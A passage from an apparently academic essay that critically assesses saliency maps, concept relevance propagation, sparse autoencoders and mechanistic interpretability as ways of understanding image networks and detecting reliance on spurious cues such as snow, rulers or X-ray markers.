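A map can still be useful if the person looking at it can work out what the network uses in the highlighted region. Like Alqaraawi and colleagues, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested how well people could predict a network's answers, but *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* used 1,150 participants and three tasks. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers, predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and repeated this twice with other pictures. While studying, some saw maps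 from one of six methods, a control group saw maps computed from the picture alone, and others saw no maps. Nobody saw maps of the new pictures.

In the first task, the network was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar outlines, so participants had to notice details like the veins or the leaf margin. In the third, it distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, and half of the pictures were ones it got wrong. The table shows each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of participants who saw no maps, averaged over the three sessions. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

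| Maps shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, raising average accuracy from about 62 to 82 per cent. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant improvements. For the leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave significant improvements. No method helped with the foxes.

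Colin and colleagues found that scores on a deletion test did not predict which maps would help people. In the first two tasks, some of the best-scoring methods helped least. The visual complexity of the maps did not explain why they failed with the foxes. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, according to a standard measure of visual similarity. A highlighted patch of snow suggests that the network uses snow. A highlighted ear is much less informative when both animals have ears, because the viewer also needs to know whether the network responds to a pointed tip, a broad base or something else.

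This diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. Colin and colleagues did not test whether giving participants the missing information about the foxes improved their predictions. Knowing where to look can also sometimes be enough even when two classes look alike, as with the leaves, presumably because people can then spot the difference themselves.

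Thomas Fel, one of the researchers on that study, pursued two responses in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel 2024). The first was to train networks to match human explanations as well as to give correct answers, which also made them more accurate. But this produces a new network, so it is little help to a scientist trying to understand an existing one. The second was to look for "what" inside the network, using his method CRAFT, which automatically extracts concepts from a network and estimates how important each one is.

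### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat and colleagues designed concept relevance propagation (CRP) to answer both "where" and "what" for a single prediction. It extends LRP, which passes an output score back through the network. CRP separates the part of the score that passes through each channel, meaning the feature map of one filter in a hidden layer:

1. The software runs the network on a picture and takes the score for one class, such as "malignant".
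2. It passes the score back layer by layer, dividing it among the nodes as LRP does.
3. At a chosen hidden layer, it keeps the share that belongs to one channel, sets the other shares to zero, and continues back to the pixels. This produces a map for that channel alone.
4. It adds up the scores in this map to find how much the channel contributed to the answer, then repeats the process for other channels.
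5. It searches a collection of pictures for those in which the channel contributed most to the class, and crops each picture to the relevant part.
6. A person looks at the cropped pictures and decides what the channel responds to.

The rule for the backward pass is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the share at node j, zᵢⱼ is the contribution of node i to node j, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions. The value of mⱼ is 0 for nodes in the chosen layer that are outside the selected channel, and 1 for all other nodes. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a mole has a score of 3.5 in the ordinary LRP map, of which 2 came through a channel for irregular outlines and 1.5 through a channel for brown patches. The ordinary map shows only the total of 3.5, while CRP produces a separate map for each channel.

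For the northern flicker, CRP identified channels that seemed to respond to red spots, black eyes, dots and stripes. The dotted texture of the plumage was the most important feature, although the ordinary map was brightest on the head.

CRP can also reveal differences in how a network uses similar features. Achtibat and colleagues studied four channels that responded to buttons or keys in a version of VGG-16. When the network classified a picture as a remote control, two channels for round buttons counted for that answer, while a channel for rectangular keyboard keys counted against it. For a laptop, the roles were almost reversed. An ordinary map adds these positive and negative contributions together.

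Achtibat and colleagues compared CRP with four other methods in a test with 25 participants per method. They trained one network to use a black border around pictures as a cue and another to ignore it. Participants judged from the explanations whether the border had affected the network's answer. With CRP, they were right in 89 per cent of cases where the border mattered and 73 per cent where it did not. The figures for Grad-CAM, the second-best method, were 75 and 53 per cent. Participants who saw integrated gradients maps did about as well as guessing, at 54 and 50 per cent, but were the most confident.

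This is good evidence that CRP can help people check for a known cue, but weaker evidence that it can show what features a network uses, because participants knew which cue to look for and the border was in a different place from the object. In a harder test, participants would have to determine whether a network had used the colour or the shape of the same object.

The last step of CRP also depends on human judgement. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that they named the channels from their own impression of the cropped pictures. One channel they examined responded to faint watermarks in pictures of several kinds of object, but also to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. "Thin pale lines" might be a fair name for all three, but someone who had seen only one group of pictures would have chosen a different name. CRP also inherits the properties of the LRP rules it uses,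 so versions that count only positive contributions may lose information in the way Sixt and colleagues described.

### Sparse autoencoders

Channels are difficult to interpret when each one responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them. It takes the activations of one layer and rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. A typical version has two steps:

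a = ReLU(Wz + b)

ẑ = Va + c

The vector z contains the layer's activations, and a contains the strengths of the new features. The second step uses these strengths to reconstruct the activations as ẑ. The matrices W and V and the vectors b and c are set by training, which minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ·Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ controls the balance between them. The autoencoder is called "sparse" because most of the strengths are zero for any one input.

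Researchers first developed sparse autoencoders mainly for language models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes more recent work that uses them to find features such as object parts and textures in image networks. These features don't come with names, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), for example, they looked at the pictures that activated a feature most. One feature responded to several related categories, and another responded to a much more varied group of pictures. This method shows what tends to activate a feature, but not how the feature affects the network's answer.

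Attribution methods can estimate that effect by scoring the autoencoder's features instead of pixels. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared such scores with the results of changing the features directly. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million weights, and an autoencoder that found 32,768 features in one of the model's layers. They trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They used SHAP and other methods to score how much each feature contributed to the probes' answers.

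Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects of 116 features by increasing each one's strength inside the language model and recording how much the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table shows rank correlations between the attribution scores and the measured effects, first for the size of the effect and then for its direction.

| Probe and method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
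|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, its own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP weakly indicated which features had large effects, but it did not reliably indicate whether they made the model more positive or more negative. The linear probe's own weights were much better at indicating direction. Scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and a variant of gradient times input agreed with one another far better than with the measured effects. For the small neural network, the correlations between methods were 0.42 to 0.80. A researcher who took this agreement as confirmation would have been too confident.

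Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. They measured how often a feature whose activation had changed scored higher than a randomly chosen feature whose activation had not, where 0.5 is chance. For SHAP, the result was 0.79 when they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, and 0.52 when they deleted a sentence's only emotional word. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so no single feature stands out.

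The experiment used one small language model and one task, so the results do not show that SHAP would do badly on the features of an image network. The main comparison was also mismatched, because the SHAP scores explained the probes, while the measured effects were on the language model. A feature might help a probe recognise a positive review without making the model more likely to write "wonderful". Even so, the results are a good reason to change a feature and observe the effect before believing its SHAP score.

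### Whether these methods rescue Sullivan's claim

CRP and SHAP on internal features are still attribution methods, but they divide an output among channels or learned features instead of pixels. Fel found that concept-based methods generally extract concepts and then estimate their importance, and that the second step implicitly uses attribution. Choices about baselines and how to remove features therefore matter here too.

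A defender of Sullivan could welcome these methods. Sullivan offered the saliency map as one example of the "indirect means" by which modellers can check a network's features, and CRP is another. Modellers can use it to discover that a network relies on a dotted texture without tracing all of its weights. This supports her broader view that modellers can learn something useful about how a network works at a high level while much of its implementation remains unknown.

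But these methods are also evidence that maps of the input were not enough. Sullivan wrote that saliency maps satisfy our need for high-level details even though they leave several mid-level dependencies hidden. CRP identifies which features a network uses by examining its hidden layers, which are part of that middle level. If a scientist needs to examine those layers to identify the features, the line between high-level knowledge and implementation is less clear than Sullivan's argument suggests.

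Experiments with edited inputs offer Sullivan a better defence. A researcher could smooth the outlines of moles while keeping their colours, then change the colours while keeping the outlines, and compare the network's scores. This would provide evidence about which features the network uses without examining its internals. The main limitation is that researchers can only test features they have thought of. Internal methods can suggest others, which researchers can then test with edited images.

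### Discovering how the parts work together

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that even a good list of features would leave out how a network works as a whole. They want researchers to discover a trained network's functional organisation, as biologists do with organisms, by dividing what the network does into smaller functions, finding the parts that perform each one, and working out how the parts interact. Researchers can then check their account by building a working copy of the mechanism. Kästner and Crook think the outputs of individual explanation methods usually cannot provide this knowledge, however many a researcher collects.

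Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image network, by Chris Olah and colleagues. The researchers generated images that strongly activated individual neurons and sorted the neurons into families, one of which seemed to detect curves. They followed the connections back to the input and found that early layers detect simple edges, which later layers combine into lines and then curves. They also showed the neurons artificial curves with different colours and fills, to rule out that they responded only to particular curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the same procedure, and it responded to pictures much as the original did. The mechanism involved about 50,000 weights, but the researchers could describe it in a few sentences.

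This is far stronger evidence about "what" than a heatmap provides. If the researchers had misunderstood the mechanism, their hand-built copy would probably not have behaved like the original. Duede argues that if every unit helps to represent everything, there is no reason to expect individual units to have specific meanings. The curve detectors show that some do, at least in early layers. The channel that responds to watermarks, whiskers and webs suggests that units in later layers may have less specific meanings.

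However, this example covers only curve detection, one function within the first five layers of InceptionV1, so it does not show that researchers can explain a whole network. Kästner and Crook themselves present the study as a proof of principle. They also consider the objection that models such as GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, are far too complex for this approach. They reply that researchers do not need to examine every weight, because patterns recur and an abstract description is often enough. They answer the objection that biologists still do not understand the brain by arguing that researchers have complete access to a network and can run any experiment on it. These are good reasons to try, but the approach still takes a lot of time and skilled work. Kästner and Crook accept that the effort may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

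Their argument that other methods cannot do the job is less convincing. They discuss CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. A map that highlighted the label would not explain this mistake. Researchers later found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which does help explain it. But a researcher could learn to predict similar mistakes by putting labels on 50 other objects, without knowing about the neurons. Knowing the mechanism is most useful when nobody has thought to try the labels.

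Kästner and Crook think the two approaches are complementary. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, agrees that saliency methods alone may not explain a network's mechanism completely, but thinks they can help researchers find the parts that deserve closer study. Sullivan's argument mostly requires knowing which features a network uses, so it does not require a complete mechanism for every network. Her argument is more vulnerable when scientists use a network in conditions they have not tested. A hospital might know that its mole network relies on irregular outlines, but not how the network combines them with skin colour. The hospital could then be wrong about how the network will perform on patients with darker skin than those in the training pictures.

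## Whether maps reveal reliance on the wrong cue

A saliency map can be useful to someone who doesn't understand the whole network. Suppose a hospital uses a network to classify photographs of moles, and its doctors tend to photograph worrying moles with a ruler beside them. If the saliency maps are bright over the ruler, the hospital has a reason to distrust the network, even if nobody knows how it combines its other features.

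Sullivan's argument is most convincing here. She writes that looking at saliency maps "goes a long way in determining the suitability of the model", because modellers can use them to find and rule out networks that rely on a proxy. Her examples are a classifier that separates dogs from wolves by the snow in the background and one that detects tanks by the time of day. But neither is a case where a map caught a fault that the network's makers had overlooked.

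### Wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained the wolf classifier badly in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

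They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. At this point 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME explanations of the same ten answers, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

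The change is large, but the students looked at the same pictures twice, and no comparison group simply looked again. The later husky and wolf experiment by Colin, Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by including a control group. Fel explains that any map might make people pay closer attention, but the control group's maps did not help, so the improvement must have come from what the other maps showed.

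Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a test with text, which is better evidence in one respect because they had not planted the fault. They trained two classifiers to sort online posts about Christianity and atheism. The first used everything in the posts, including message headers and authors' names, and scored 94.0 per cent on test posts from the same source. The second learned from posts without many of these giveaways and scored 88.6 per cent. On websites about religion, however, the first scored 57.3 per cent and the second 69.0 per cent. People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, were good at picking the better classifier after seeing which words drove its answers, although the test scores favoured the worse one. However, readers can see from a highlighted word what the classifier used as well as where it was, while a highlighted patch of pixels often shows only where.

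### The tank story

Nobody has found a source for the tank story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects dozens of versions and concludes that the story probably never happened. In some versions the army photographed its tanks on sunny days and the empty forest on cloudy days, and in others the weather is reversed. In others the network learned the angle of the shadows or a difference in film development. The versions also differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold it in a book the same year.

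In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and the army liked the results enough to classify the final reports. Neither their 1964 paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention a failure. In an email printed in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Ed Fredkin claimed that the story began with him. He recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, and standing up to say that one picture was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. The essay suggests that people who repeated this remark turned a possible fault into an actual one. This is plausible, but Fredkin wrote the email about fifty years later, and nobody has shown that the speaker was Kanal or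 Randall.

Even if the story were true, it would be a poor advertisement for saliency maps. Suppose a network really did measure the average brightness of a picture with n pixels:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The plain gradient is 1/n at every pixel, so the map is uniform. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give each pixel the score xᵢ/n, so the map is a faint copy of the photograph, including the tank. Both maps are correct, but a viewer would have to know what to look for to infer from either one that the network responds to brightness.

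### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

A much better example comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that many of these teams had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different sources. A network can do well on such data just by recognising where each X-ray came from.

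They trained networks the way the earlier teams had. Their first collection drew on 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital and 408 X-rays with it that other researchers had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The second drew on 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the first collection did well on new X-rays from it but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second also did badly on the first, although their positive and negative training X-rays came from the same region.

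So DeGrave and colleagues knew something was wrong before they drew any maps. They also checked some innocent explanations for the problem. It appeared in simpler networks too, and it remained when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

To find out what the networks were using, they chose expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines:

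φᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of [ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

Each baseline x′ was a negative X-ray from the training set, and α ran from 0 to 1 as before. The maps were sometimes bright over the lungs, where doctors look for signs of COVID-19. But they were also often bright over the letters marking the left or right side of the body, arrows added to the published figures, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these other places. In one positive X-ray, the diaphragm was the only bright region.

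DeGrave and colleagues then edited X-rays to test what the maps suggested. They swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing the odds by about 280. When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive X-ray's log odds by more, and only four raised the negative X-ray's by more. In another negative X-ray, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tend to be in the positive X-rays, and the log odds rose by 6.57. Only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

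DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back. This method pointed to some of the same proxies without using saliency maps. The generative networks often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. They also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, so the X-rays did contain real signs of disease that a network could learn. The original networks' classifications usually changed when they were given the altered X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the original networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

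The maps were valuable in this study because they narrowed the possible proxies to a few that the researchers could test. But the drop in performance had already alerted the researchers to a problem, and they used edited X-rays to prove it. A researcher who had seen only a few maps that highlighted the lungs could easily have approved these networks.

The choice of method could have the same effect. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps of another network were consistently bright over the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, although they also showed some reliance on proxies. Finer maps made from gradients also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations.

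Testing a network at another hospital can also miss reliance on the wrong cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, about as well in pictures from new hospitals as in pictures from the original ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network could use it as a proxy for the disease and still pass the test.

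### Planted faults

Researchers who plant a fault know what a good map should show. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained networks to distinguish birds from dogs and planted several kinds of fault. In one, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then correctly classified 97 per cent of pictures of only sky or bamboo forest, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

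Most of the maps revealed the network's reliance on the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that was zero over the animal and everywhere else matched the map that the same method produced for the background alone. The similarity (SSIM) ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across 15 methods. Against a stricter ideal map, equally bright over the whole background, 13 of the methods scored 0.44 to 0.70 and the other two scored less than 0.1.

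The maps were far less useful for finding mislabelled training pictures. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the training pictures the wrong label. They then compared maps of the same picture from two networks, one that had learned the correct label and one that had learned the wrong one. The similarity between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99, so a person looking at the map would have had little chance of spotting the error.

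Maps can also look normal when a network processes a kind of picture it has never seen. When a network trained on handwritten digits and one trained on clothing both processed pictures of clothing, their plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70, even though the rank correlation between the maps' pixels was almost zero.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with a network's answers and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

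| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training pictures | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected the network trained on mislabelled pictures most firmly, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. Most of them noticed that the maps for the network that relied on the background did not highlight what they expected, but their ratings of that network varied widely, and some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people can judge a network by its answers when the task is naming dogs, and might depend more on maps in a field they know less about. But they would also be less able to tell a sensible map from a strange one in such a field.

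### Cues nobody suspects

The sky and the bamboo were in every picture and filled most of it. Modellers need more help with small or rare cues that they haven't thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. When the task was to estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray, for example, the tag appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

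They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue to pictures from other classes changed its answer to the cue's class more than 85 per cent of the time. Each cue changed a normal network's answer in this way less than 10 per cent of the time. They then gave both networks pictures with the tag and measured how similar each network's maps were to an ideal map that marked only the tag.

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
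|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of the networks that used the tag marked it, but the maps of the normal networks marked it almost as much. For dogs, the normal networks' plain gradient maps marked it slightly more. Someone who saw a bright tag would therefore have had little reason to conclude that the network used it rather than that the network was normal. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even to someone who knew about the blur.

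When the tag was missing from a picture, the maps could not highlight it. *Post hoc Explanations* also compares maps of the two networks for such pictures. For hands, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The low scores mean that the maps differed, but networks trained separately can differ for many reasons, and a modeller usually has no normal network to compare with. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives a simple case of the same problem. A network had learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures. When it misclassified a picture without the patch, Grad-CAM could not show why. The researchers had to trace the mistake back to the training pictures that had influenced the answer.

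In the 2022 study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated networks on the same five-point scale. Some were told that the network might rely on an irrelevant cue. Among those who were not told, the median rating for a network that relied on one was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. So the maps made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Telling people about possible cues did not lower the rating with SmoothGrad, but it lowered the median to 2 with TCAV, a method that measures how much a network's answer depends on a concept the user names in advance.

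*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful that some methods can detect cues nobody suspected and proposes a score for comparing methods of different types. The score rates the methods themselves, so a good score would not show that people notice the cue when they look at the maps.

More recent methods try to find proxies without relying on someone happening to notice them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each picture into meaningful segments, such as objects and their surroundings, and lists the average score of each segment in a table covering many pictures. On a set of altered ImageNet photographs and a second dataset, the tables revealed proxies present in only a small fraction of the pictures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups similar maps, as Lapuschkin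 and colleagues did, and then masks or suppresses the regions they mark to see whether the network's performance changes. The second step matters most because it tests whether the network depends on those regions.

Both approaches work best for cues found in a particular part of the picture, and many cues are not. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that networks can use an X-ray's overall contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine that took it, as proxies for COVID-19. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that networks can also tell a patient's sex from chest X-rays and brain scans by signs that people cannot see. Achara and colleagues compare how maps rank different regions across many pictures, which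 can locate such a cue, but someone must first suspect that sex matters.

### Bright regions that are not proxies

The high scores that normal networks got in the 2022 study also occur with cues other than hospital tags. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first version, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a faint watermark over part of the image. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. In the third, none did.

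Only networks trained on the uneven watermarks learned to use the watermark as a proxy for the animal. Clark and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a network would correctly rank a random picture of one animal against a random picture of the other. Networks trained on the uneven watermarks scored 0.92 on pictures watermarked the same way, but 0.79 on pictures with evenly spread watermarks. Networks trained on evenly spread watermarks scored 0.89 on both.

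The maps barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, and measured how bright each map was over the watermark compared with the whole picture. Whether the picture had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in this measure, while the network's training explained at most 3 per cent. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector.

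This result seriously challenges the common practice of treating a bright watermark as proof of a fault. It applies to the horse classifier's maps, since one version of LRP tested had the same settings as in the horse study, but edited pictures had already confirmed that the classifier relied on the copyright tag. The experiment is limited because Clark and colleagues used absolute values, which discard the signs that help integrated gradients pass the randomisation test, and did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or LIME.

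Some of these bright watermarks may even be correct. Suppose pixel x₁ shows fur with a watermark over it, and pixel x₂ shows only the watermark. A network that wants the brightness of the fur has to subtract one from the other:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂

If the fur has brightness 1 and the watermark adds 2, the pixels are (3, 2) and the output is 1. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give the scores (3, −2). The map correctly marks x₂ as a pixel the network uses, but x₂ contains no information about the animal. The network subtracts it to cancel the watermark's effect on x₁. Similarly, a hospital that rejected a mole network because its maps were bright over the ruler could be rejecting a network that uses the ruler only to cancel its effect on other pixels.

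### Rejecting a network and clearing one

How strongly a bright ruler counts against the mole network depends on how often the ruler would be bright anyway. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after = odds before × P(bright | network uses ruler) / P(bright | network does not)

Suppose one network in ten trained on such photographs uses the ruler as a proxy, and the maps highlight the ruler for 90 per cent of the networks that use it and 60 per cent of those that don't. These figures are invented, but the 60 per cent is high for the reason Clark's experiment suggests. A map that highlights the ruler then raises the probability that the network uses it from 10 to only 14 per cent, while a map that doesn't lowers it to less than 3 per cent. Neither result is conclusive, but if the map highlights the ruler, the hospital can remove the ruler from the photographs and see whether the network's answers change.

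With these figures, the dark ruler is the more informative result. It still doesn't show that the network has no fault, because it is evidence about the ruler alone. The network could be using ink on the skin, the sharpness of the camera or something nobody has thought of. Showing that a network has no fault requires ruling out every proxy, even though confirming one is enough to show that it has a fault.

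Both judgements also depend on what the viewer knows. DeGrave and colleagues could treat a bright diaphragm as suspicious because they knew where radiologists look for COVID-19. In some of their tests of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users and assumed that they could recognise an untrustworthy feature, which real users often can't do. If maps of the mole network were bright over the skin next to the mole, a dermatologist might suspect a proxy, but the network might instead be using a sign of cancer that doctors had missed. Sullivan hopes that networks will discover new patterns of this kind, but these are the patterns for which existing knowledge least helps a viewer judge whether the map shows a fault or a discovery.

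People can use medical knowledge to detect a proxy without any map. Sullivan herself says that the makers of deep patient, the network that predicts disease from medical records, noticed that it was bad at predicting a common form of diabetes that should have been easy to predict. They suspected that the network had partly learned which tests doctors order. That is little help in predicting diabetes, because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups.

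Sullivan could reply that no scientific test rules out every possible error. We have more reason to trust a network when it passes tests that it would probably have failed if it had a fault, and maps can be among those tests. This is a good reply for cues that researchers have listed, that have a definite place in the picture, and that the chosen method has detected in networks known to use them. If maps of many photographs are dark over the ruler and the ink, and removing both leaves the answers unchanged, the hospital has good reason to think that the network relies on neither.

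But this doesn't establish Sullivan's premise that maps, or tests like them, are "enough" to provide the high-level knowledge that understanding requires. She needs modellers to know that the network relies on relevant features, and the absence of a few suspected proxies doesn't show that it does. The premise is more defensible if her phrase "different types of saliency testing" includes edited pictures and tests at other hospitals. Most of the evidence that a network is suitable would then come from those experiments, and maps would help researchers decide which ones to run.

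## Whether a map explains a network or only displays it

Suppose the hospital has compared thousands of maps, edited hundreds of photographs, and found that its network relies on the irregular outlines of moles rather than on rulers. The network then classifies the mole in a new photograph as malignant. When a doctor asks why, the software displays a heatmap with a bright line around the mole. The doctor now knows roughly which part of the photograph the network used. Whether the heatmap also explains the classification depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers who have applied theories of explanation to neural networks disagree.

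### What an explanation needs

One well-known standard comes from the philosopher James Woodward. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applied it to explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops saliency maps and similar tools. For Woodward, an explanation combines a statement of the actual case with a general rule about how changes in one thing go with changes in another. The rule must be at least roughly true, it must give the outcome that actually occurred, and it must correctly give a different outcome for at least one other case. For a network b and an input x₁, Buijsman asks for a rule G with

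G(x₁) = b(x₁) ± ε and G(x₂) = b(x₂) ± ε, where b(x₂) ≠ b(x₁)

Here x₂ is some altered input and ε is the error we are willing to accept.

The rule matters as much as the altered case. If a baseball breaks a window, it helps to hear that a slower ball would not have broken it, because we can guess the rule that glass breaks above a certain speed of impact. Hearing that the window would have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, because the ball would have dropped short, explains very little to someone who doesn't know how gravity works. Buijsman cites an experiment with a system that recommended insulin doses. People who saw two contrasting cases for each decision did no better than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw a rule, such as one about alcohol intake, were better at identifying the factor behind a decision, but not at predicting new decisions.

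The rule should also be at a suitable level of description. One image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "The picture is mostly yellow" explains the mistake better than a list of particular pixels, such as a saliency map, because it probably also covers pictures where other pixels are yellow.

Buijsman concludes that saliency maps do not explain a network's outputs, because they show which pixels are relevant but not why. They can still suggest an explanation. Maps of a classifier that recognises the tench, a freshwater fish, were bright over human fingers. Most photographs of a tench show somebody holding it. A person who notices the bright fingers can propose that the network classifies an image as a tench when it shows fingers around a fish, and then test that rule.

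### Which "what if" questions a map answers

Buijsman's verdict is easier to assess if we treat the scores in a map as predictions. The earlier example function, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.1·x₂, outputs 1.1 at (2, 1). Its plain gradient there is (0, 0.1), and its integrated gradients are (1, 0.1). The table shows what a reader would predict from each pair of scores if they assumed that the output changes in proportion to the input.

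| Change to the input | Actual output | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ rises from 1 to 1.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| x₁ falls from 2 to 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| x₁ falls from 2 to 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Both fall to 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Each method is reliable only for the kind of input change used in its definition. The gradient is reliable for very small changes. Integrated gradients are reliable when the whole input changes to the baseline, as in the last row. They also succeed in the first and third rows, but only because of this particular function. Occlusion is reliable when the chosen filler replaces one region at a time, but not when it replaces two at once.

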